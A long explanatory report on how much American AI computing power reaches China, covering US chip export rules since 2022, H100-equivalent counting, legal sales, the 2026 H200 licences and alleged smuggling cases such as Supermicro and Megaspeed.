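# How Much American AI Computing Power Reaches China, and Whether US Export Controls Hold Chinese AI Back

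## What do the US controls restrict, and how is computing power counted?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused licences by default. Chinese companies have kept building AI models, partly on American chips. Observers disagree about how much American computing power still reaches Chinese developers and whether the limits slow those developers down.

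The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, holds that the controls worked. It estimated in 2025 that the United States had a fivefold lead over China in AI supercomputing capacity, and it pointed out that Chinese technology firms themselves name the chip shortage as their worst bottleneck. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, thinks nearly the opposite. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips even when they are worse, so an American ban gave Beijing what it wanted. An expert comment, Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), predicts that limits on chips alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

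### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that multiplies and adds many thousands of numbers at a time. A language model consists of billions of stored numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of making or running it is multiplying those parameters by other numbers.

Training builds a model from data. The chips run text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, adjust every parameter slightly and repeat. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers spread the work over thousands. The chips have to combine their corrections at each step before continuing, and slow links between them leave fast chips idle. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) traces the growth of these clusters from 2019, when systems of more than 10,000 chips were rare, to 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI had 200,000 in a single system called Colossus.

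Inference, which is running the finished model for users, strains a chip differently. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again while doing comparatively little arithmetic. The limit is then often memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. Chip designers raise it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor, which are themselves under export control and scarce in China. Reading the user's prompt and answering many users at once, however, both take a lot of arithmetic. A chip can therefore be poor at one job and very good at another, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has designed chips for China with this in mind.

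### The chip rules, 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category of controlled chip, required a licence for sales to China from 21 October and set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS cited military uses, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems, as well as surveillance. The category covered chips that met thresholds for both arithmetic performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, gives the data exchange threshold as 600 gigabytes per second.

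Nvidia stayed below that second threshold with the A800 and H800, which nearly matched its leading chips of the time, the A100 and H100, in arithmetic speed but had slower links. Chinese firms bought them lawfully for about a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by no longer using link speed as a test, the National Law Review reported. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the purpose was to ensure that the controls covered chips for AI training. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, also extended the controls to many more countries and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China.

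The next China-only chip was the H20, which had far less arithmetic power but fast memory. Nvidia sold it from about February 2024 until April 2025, according to sales notes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. That April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge, and ITIF (2025) objected that the government was blocking a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the government's own rules. In July 2025 the administration said it would let sales resume.

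On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a stronger chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip stays under two limits. Its "total processing performance", which is its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the two limits as stand-ins for a chip's usefulness in advanced training.

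Under the conditions, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and the Chinese shipments may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The old presumption of denial still applies to Chinese-owned data centres outside China.

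In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculates that the new ceiling is 13 times the old one. The increase from chip to chip is smaller, since the Institute for Progress rates the H200 at almost six times the H20. McGuire would deny China all AI chips, and he doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove an exporter's certification false. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) likewise calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

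Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap what Chinese AI can do, slow its advance or just shape the conditions under which it develops. Whether the controls have failed depends on the goal. A strong Chinese chatbot would count against a policy of capping capability, but it is weak evidence against a policy of slowing progress, because nobody knows how good the chatbot would have been with unlimited chips.

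### Four sources, and three ways to count them

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, divides the supply into four:

- chips that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad;
- smuggled chips, meaning controlled chips that someone moved into China without the required licence;
- chips that Chinese companies such as Huawei designed themselves;
- remote access, the use over a network of chips that stay in a data centre outside China.

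Legal chip sales appear in company accounts, and Chinese chipmakers publish some figures. Smugglers hide their sales, and cloud companies rarely disclose what share of their machines serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies and got no figure from any of them. The H200 rule covers remote access only in limited ways, and a separate rule of November 2026 deals with rented chips.

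Remote access also means that China's computing power can be counted by owner, location or user. A cluster in Malaysia that an American cloud company owns and a Chinese developer rents would count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's study of chip ownership counts by owner and does not explicitly model smuggled chips. Its newer study of chip imports counts by location. On that basis, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk gets a higher share for China because it counts all the computing power Chinese developers can use, wherever it is located, so both shares could be right.

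Computing power can also be counted as a stock, all the chips held at a given date, or as a flow, the chips acquired in a year. Export rules restrict the flow but don't remove chips that buyers already have. BIS defended the short notice of its 2022 rule on this basis, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components for supercomputers.

Over time, though, new purchases come to exceed the older stock. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held steady, the total stock would also multiply by 2.5 each year. The previous year's stock would then be 1/2.5, or 40%, of the present one, so the latest year's purchases would make up 60% and the last two years' 84%. China's purchases have been far less steady because the rules kept changing, but this growth is why one year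 of open sales can add more computing power than all earlier years combined, and why an estimate of China's stock is out of date within months.

### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in power, most researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). They use Nvidia's H100 as the standard because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the method, which divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. These operations are calculations on numbers eight binary digits long, a common format for both training and inference. The ratios below are calculated from ChinaTalk's unit counts and totals, which rest largely on Epoch AI's data.

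| 1,000 chips of this type | What the chip is | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | H100 with slower links, for China until October 2023 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Hopper chip with much less arithmetic power, for China from 2024 | about 150 |
| Nvidia B200 | Blackwell, the generation after Hopper; not open to sale in China | about 2,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Chinese chip | about 340 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Its stronger successor | about 770 |

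So smuggling in 1,000 B200s adds as much to the total as lawfully importing almost 17,000 H20s. Some recent estimates instead use B300-equivalents, based on a newer Blackwell chip. The method is the same, but the unit is larger, so the totals are smaller.

Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it uses specifications on paper. For example, the H800 scores a full 1.0, although Nvidia had slowed the links that matter when thousands of chips train one model together. The choice of number format also affects the comparison. The Institute for Progress notes that Blackwell chips are substantially more powerful than Hopper chips when counting 4-bit operations.

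Counts of computing power also leave out memory, as the H20 shows. Tang and Tran put it at a sixth of the H200's power, while ITIF, arguing against the April 2025 licence requirement, called its specifications comparable to the H100's. ITIF's comparison is far off for raw arithmetic but reasonable for memory, since the H20 has slightly more than the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported before the H20 went on sale that one of Nvidia's new China-only designs ran language models over 20% faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives the H20 a 20% higher peak rate of tokens per second than the H100, and a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip handles few requests at once.

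Those are favourable conditions for the H20. Serving many requests at once takes more computation, which is the chip's weakness. To serve the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Together with SGLang*) had to depart from common practice and design their system around the chip's fast memory and low computing throughput. The H20 serves models well, but it takes more engineering work. Its score of 0.15 is a fair measure of its usefulness for training but a poor one for inference.

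In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A country's share of one may therefore be a poor guide to its share of the other.

Software and reliability are harder to capture in an index. ChinaTalk calls the quality of Huawei's chips and the software that runs on them an open question, so the figure of 770 for the Ascend 910C is closer to an upper bound than a measurement. Nvidia does not service smuggled Nvidia chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running. Totals in H100e also include chips that nobody is using, because Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, even before they are installed,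 and does not subtract those that have worn out. It expects worn-out chips to have only a small effect while sales grow so fast.

### Where the ranges come from

Almost every figure on this subject is an estimate, and careful estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Uncertainty in an input makes the result uncertain too. For example, if a company earned $12 billion from a chip priced between $10,000 and $15,000, the range Epoch AI uses for the H20 in 2024, it sold between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips.

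When an estimate depends on many uncertain inputs, researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, which is a range of values with some more likely than others. A computer draws one value at random for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 draws to estimate the chips smuggled in 2025, and got a median of 312,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

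Running more draws smooths the curve but adds no knowledge about smuggling, so a large number of draws makes such a result look more reliable than it is. The interval is only as good as the ranges the researcher chose. ChinaTalk acknowledges this. It raised its median estimate of 240,000 by 30% after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Estimates of legal sales can be checked against outside figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Nobody publishes a comparable total for smuggled or rented chips.

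ChinaTalk estimates that 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together. It got this range by adding the low ends of the two yearly ranges and adding the high ends. That gives a correct 90% interval only if the errors in both years run in the same direction. If the errors are independent, both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true 90% interval is narrower.

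## How many American chips has China bought legally?

Of the four sources of supply, legal purchase is the best documented. As listed companies, Nvidia and its American rival AMD must report their sales to investors, and nearly everything they legally sold to China between late 2022 and 2025 was a chip designed only for that market. The number of those chips sold is therefore roughly the number China bought. ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases came to a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. It trusts this figure more than any other part of its estimate of all Chinese computing power, and it is confident in that total only to within an order of magnitude.

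### The count, chip by chip

ChinaTalk includes only confirmed orders.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
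| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but just under half of the computing power. The H800 provided a quarter of the computing power in about a year of sales.

The A100 figure is the least certain. Nvidia sold the chip worldwide before any controls existed, so Epoch AI had to estimate what share went to China. ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of the uncertainty range to that guess.

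The H20 figure is easier to check. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all made before the licence requirement of 9 April. It also reported $2.5 billion of orders that it could not ship. At the $10,000 to $15,000 a chip that Epoch AI uses for 2024, the sales amount to roughly 310,000 to 460,000 H20s in about ten weeks. That is somewhat faster than the average pace implied by ChinaTalk's total for the whole period, but of the same order of magnitude.

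ChinaTalk counts each AMD MI308X as about 0.66 H100e. That looks odd, because it is more than four times the H20's score and AMD had to design the chip under the same limits. If the true score were close to the H20's, the total would fall by about 17,000 H100e, which is well inside the interval.

Sales of the H20 hardly recovered after the administration allowed them again in the summer of 2025. Nvidia told investors that the licences it received that August had brought in about $60 million, or perhaps 5,000 chips. The count of 460,000 H100e therefore mostly covers what China had bought by April 2025. ChinaTalk left out the H200 because the regulatory status of the orders was still unresolved when it made the count.

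### The H200 licences and their ceiling

The H200 could raise the total quickly. It does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, so each H200 adds about one H100e, as much as six or seven H20s.

President Trump wanted a quarter of the revenue from chip sales under the January 2026 rule, but the American constitution restricts taxes on exports. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains how the administration may have avoided this restriction. Nvidia's chips go from Taiwan to an American laboratory for testing, and a 25% import tariff applies when they enter the country. Exporters must also certify that the chips will not be used for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. They must show that the sales will not reduce the global chip production capacity available to American customers, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers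 worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

The cap is half of American sales, so the number of chips it allows depends on an estimate of those sales, and two analyses differ a little. CNAS starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and estimates that two million were H200s. It assumes that 85% of those went to American buyers, because the United States holds about that share of the computing power outside China. Half of the resulting 1.7 million is 850,000, and adding AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, raises the cap to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. McGuire treats all two million as American sales and arrives at about one million H200s. If officials also licensed the H100 and the other chips that now qualify, CNAS estimates that the cap would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

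Even the lowest of these ceilings is nearly double ChinaTalk's total count and about twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

McGuire calls the rule strategically incoherent. He argues that a strict reading would block most or all exports, because the whole industry is short of high-bandwidth memory and exporters cannot credibly certify that Chinese orders will not reduce American supply. CNAS reports that SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60% of that memory, had sold its entire 2026 output, and that the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, said its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. McGuire argues that a loose reading would address none of the concerns that led to the controls. He also fears the precedent, because applying the same formula a year later to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, could allow 2.5 million of them into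 China and raise the computing power installed there that year by over 1,000%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

ITIF sees much less at stake in the H200. The chip uses an architecture Nvidia released in 2022. Blackwell has replaced it in American data centres, and ITIF expected a further generation, Rubin, in 2026. CNAS opposes the sales but concedes part of this argument. If American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead widens anyway. CNAS sees the harm in what China could do with the chips in the meantime, and in the pressure to license better ones next.

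### Beijing's own limits

For most of 2026 the Chinese government kept its companies far below these ceilings.

In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. CNAS noted that Beijing published no formal ban, so it could tighten or relax the restriction at will. Later that month China agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, according to Reuters reporting cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but none of the chips had arrived. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*, a Reuters report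 based on unnamed sources.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that China's government wanted its companies to keep investing in domestic chips. Chinese officials also reportedly feared that American chips might pick up hidden vulnerabilities on their way through the United States, so sending them that way to collect Trump's 25% may itself have put buyers off. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20.

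On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of H200s to China had begun but were "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent have since each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, which drew on the Financial Times. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, now approves every purchase and requires the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

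### Applied for, approved, ordered, delivered

In November the House committee's chairman, the Republican Brian Mast, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) carried the main figure, which many headlines repeated and which is easy to misread as a number of chips sent. The stages look like this:

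| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered | about 2 million | by January 2026 |
| H200s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy | over 400,000 | January 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that sellers applied to export | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
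| H200s reported on the Chinese mainland | about 20,000 | mid-2026 |

The 20,000 chips on the mainland come to about 5% of the January approvals. (Tom's Hardware gives 2.5%, which fits one company's delivery but not two.)

Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, breaks down some of the approvals by buyer. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could send similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi had approval for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 from AMD. The records list all these orders as "not shipped". Approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

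The AMD approvals that Mathur names total about 225,000 chips, which seems to be far more than the volume cap allows. CNAS estimated in January that all the MI325Xs AMD had ever sold worldwide equalled 97,000 H200s in computing power, and half of the American share of that is about 40,000. Unless AMD has since sold far more MI325Xs in the United States, or some of the licences cover a different chip, it could not ship most of the approved chips without breaking the cap. CNAS had warned that the administration can approve exports above the threshold whenever it likes, which makes the rule closer to a statement of current policy than a hard limit.

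The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, raises doubts about how carefully officials vetted the companies. One of them, New Matrix, had clearance to handle H200s. At its listed address in Beijing, reporters found an unfinished office with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Maginfra, another recently created company, also had a deserted office. Analysts told the reporters they believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the American blacklist for working with the Chinese military.

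Both companies had approval to assemble the chips into servers for other buyers, and the reporters did not find that any H200 had been diverted. The finding is still awkward for the Commerce Department, because the rule depends on sellers and buyers telling the truth about who will use the chips. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, McGuire says the approvals raise doubts about "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

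Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many H200s it shipped before stopping. In the quarter that ended in July, H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or less than $1 billion. For the quarter to 25 October, RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. If the licensed sales were all H200s, at an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia delivered roughly 70,000 to 135,000 of them over the two quarters. That is several times the 20,000 reported on the mainland, and Beijing's instruction to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong could explain the difference. These deliveries would raise China's lawful purchases since 2020 from about 460,000 H100e to between 530,000 and 600,000, not counting any chips AMD may have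 shipped.

Nvidia's published outlook is a poor guide to its sales in China. In August, Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the coming quarter, but then took in $2.4 billion. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the November outlook makes the same assumption. It is better read as caution than as a forecast of zero, although this time Nvidia also says that shipments have ended.

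Forecasts for the H200 also appear to have been too high. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip exports, expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 60% of them from H200s. If a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100e, like the B200, that share is about 480,000 H200s. Nvidia seems to have delivered well under a third of that. If the rest of the forecast is right, China will acquire only a little over half of Grunewald's total in 2026. Most of the gap comes from political decisions in Beijing, which a model of chip supply would not have predicted.

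### Why the figures for Nvidia's China revenue disagree

China's purchases can be counted in revenue instead of chips. Published revenue figures range from almost nothing to over a fifth of Nvidia's sales because they measure different things.

Nvidia's revenue from China was $12.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7% of its total, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The percentage agrees with Nvidia's half-year revenue of $177.8 billion. Nvidia's annual filing, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, shows $19.7 billion from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year to 25 January 2026. That was 9% of revenue, down from 19% the year before, when the H20 was on sale throughout.

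These figures count sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia switched to this method from billing addresses in late 2025, and warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere. A server that ByteDance buys for a data centre in Malaysia counts as Chinese revenue, but one that a Singaporean company buys to rent to ByteDance does not.

A large part of the $12.4 billion was probably for equipment that Chinese-owned companies bought for use abroad, so the figure does not measure chips entering China. H200s can account for less than $1 billion of it, since deliveries had barely begun. Products such as gaming chips cannot account for much of the rest, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres is only about $8 billion a quarter.

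Culper Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a company's share price falls), claims that Chinese demand made up more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year. That would be at least $43 billion, over twice what Nvidia reported. Culper's figure includes chips meant for Chinese users wherever the buyer has its headquarters. Both figures could be correct if non-Chinese companies bought at least $23 billion of hardware to rent or pass on to Chinese users. Culper has a financial interest in making Nvidia look dependent on China, while Nvidia has an interest in looking less dependent.

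Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips is 8%, according to a figure attributed to the brokerage Bernstein. This is a different measure from the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from China. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, had put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at effectively zero. He also valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion for 2026. Eight per cent of that would be $4 billion, which is close to what Nvidia seems to have earned from H200s by October, but a small fraction of what Culper thinks Chinese users are paying for.

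## What shows that banned chips reach China?

Some banned chips have certainly reached China. In October 2026 a broker admitted in an American court to helping send Nvidia servers there without a licence, and Chinese government records list universities' purchases of restricted chips. The quantity is much harder to establish. The largest sums in the news, in the billions of dollars, mostly describe orders placed in Southeast Asia or hardware that an inspector could not find there.

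### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro shipped the servers to that company, often through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. They also say Ting-Wei Sun, a broker they call a "fixer", helped hide the scheme.

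Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, the total that most headlines report. They expressly say that at least $510 million worth went to China. That figure is a minimum because it covers only servers assembled in the United States, and only the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes that allegation and therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the servers that went to China.

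Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, half the total for all the alleged diversions in its table. At the same ratio, the $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e. Nearly all of the trade was recent. Fortune (2026) reports that Company-1 accounted for $99.7 million of Supermicro's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, which already made it the eleventh-largest customer.

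The most useful detail for judging other evidence is that an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can evidently be fooled. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, at the places where Company-1 supposedly kept the real ones. Supermicro's own auditors visited in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer came later. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers.

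Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November to March 2027. Sun's plea establishes that a scheme existed and that he took part in it, but it does not bind Liaw, and no court has yet tested the prosecutors' $2.5 billion figure.

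Supermicro is not a defendant. In response to the plea, it pointed to its earlier statements that this was so and that the case had no impact on its business. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the company had acted against every employee identified. In August, after an independent review, the company said that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had already left the board.

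### Smaller prosecutions

Other cases involve far less money, but some of them have a clearer paper trail.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, at least $510 million of them sent on to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant absent |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged, October 2026 |
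| Zheng, Kelly and English | An attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand | Charged, March 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026) announced the Earthmade charges. The company's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could go without a licence. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and that a packing list shows them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an associate emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, it and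 the packing list cover both legs of the journey, which few other sources do. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the order would come to 216 H100s. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipment companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. These payments suggest a much larger business but don't show that any particular server reached China.

*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (MCAC, 2026) describes charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over chips they "sought" from a Californian company. The charges are evidence of demand and of a route through Thailand, but they don't show that any chips reached China. In the Hao Global case, Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that the 1,776 chips did reach China.

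### Megaspeed

The largest suspected smuggling case that has not led to US criminal charges involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and its head at the time, Alice Huang, soon committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI believes that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different firms.

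A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. Sky News Arabia (2025), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the visit worried American officials because some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, ready to be shipped elsewhere once the inspector left. They suspected that other chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

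According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

The missing chips could be in a warehouse, in transit, in a building that Nvidia did not visit, or with another buyer outside China, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. The type of the missing chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e because it assumes that 80% were B200s. If they were all H100s or H200s, they would have less than half that computing power.

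Reuters revealed Megaspeed's internal records in December 2026. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report and gives the sum in Singapore dollars, describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 totalling US$13.3 billion. That total is a poor measure of chips delivered, let alone smuggled, because it combines orders, deposits, loans, data centre leases and amendments to earlier deals. Reuters found nothing in the documents about hardware reaching China.

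The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, some of which probably concern the same machines. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million from Aivres, a Californian supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server maker. In another entry, Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, agreed to pay $445 million to use 2,248 "computing modules". The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers to rent them to Alibaba. Apex also appears in two entries from March 2025 for refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, together more than a quarter of the US$13.3 billion.

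These contracts partly weaken the case that chips were smuggled, because they let a Chinese customer use chips that stayed in data centres abroad, which the rules of the time largely allowed. Megaspeed could therefore earn billions from Chinese demand without moving any chips into China. But the contracts do not explain the 50,000 missing chips, since rented chips should have been at the sites when Nvidia came to count them.

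Physical evidence from Shanghai emerged in late November. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation into a data centre project linked to Alice Huang. A Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack, a cabinet of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million loan. Another had listed a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed $13.5 million. Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the filings and traced it through a public warranty database to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which says it complies with the law. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* that the New York Times separately traced almost 400 Nvidia servers to companies connected with Huang.

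A lender's record of a numbered machine is good evidence of where the machine is, but much weaker evidence of how it got there. Bloomberg could not establish whether the rack had an American licence, though a licence is unlikely because Blackwell chips are too powerful for the case-by-case review that Washington introduced in January 2026. Bloomberg also found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent the hardware to Shanghai.

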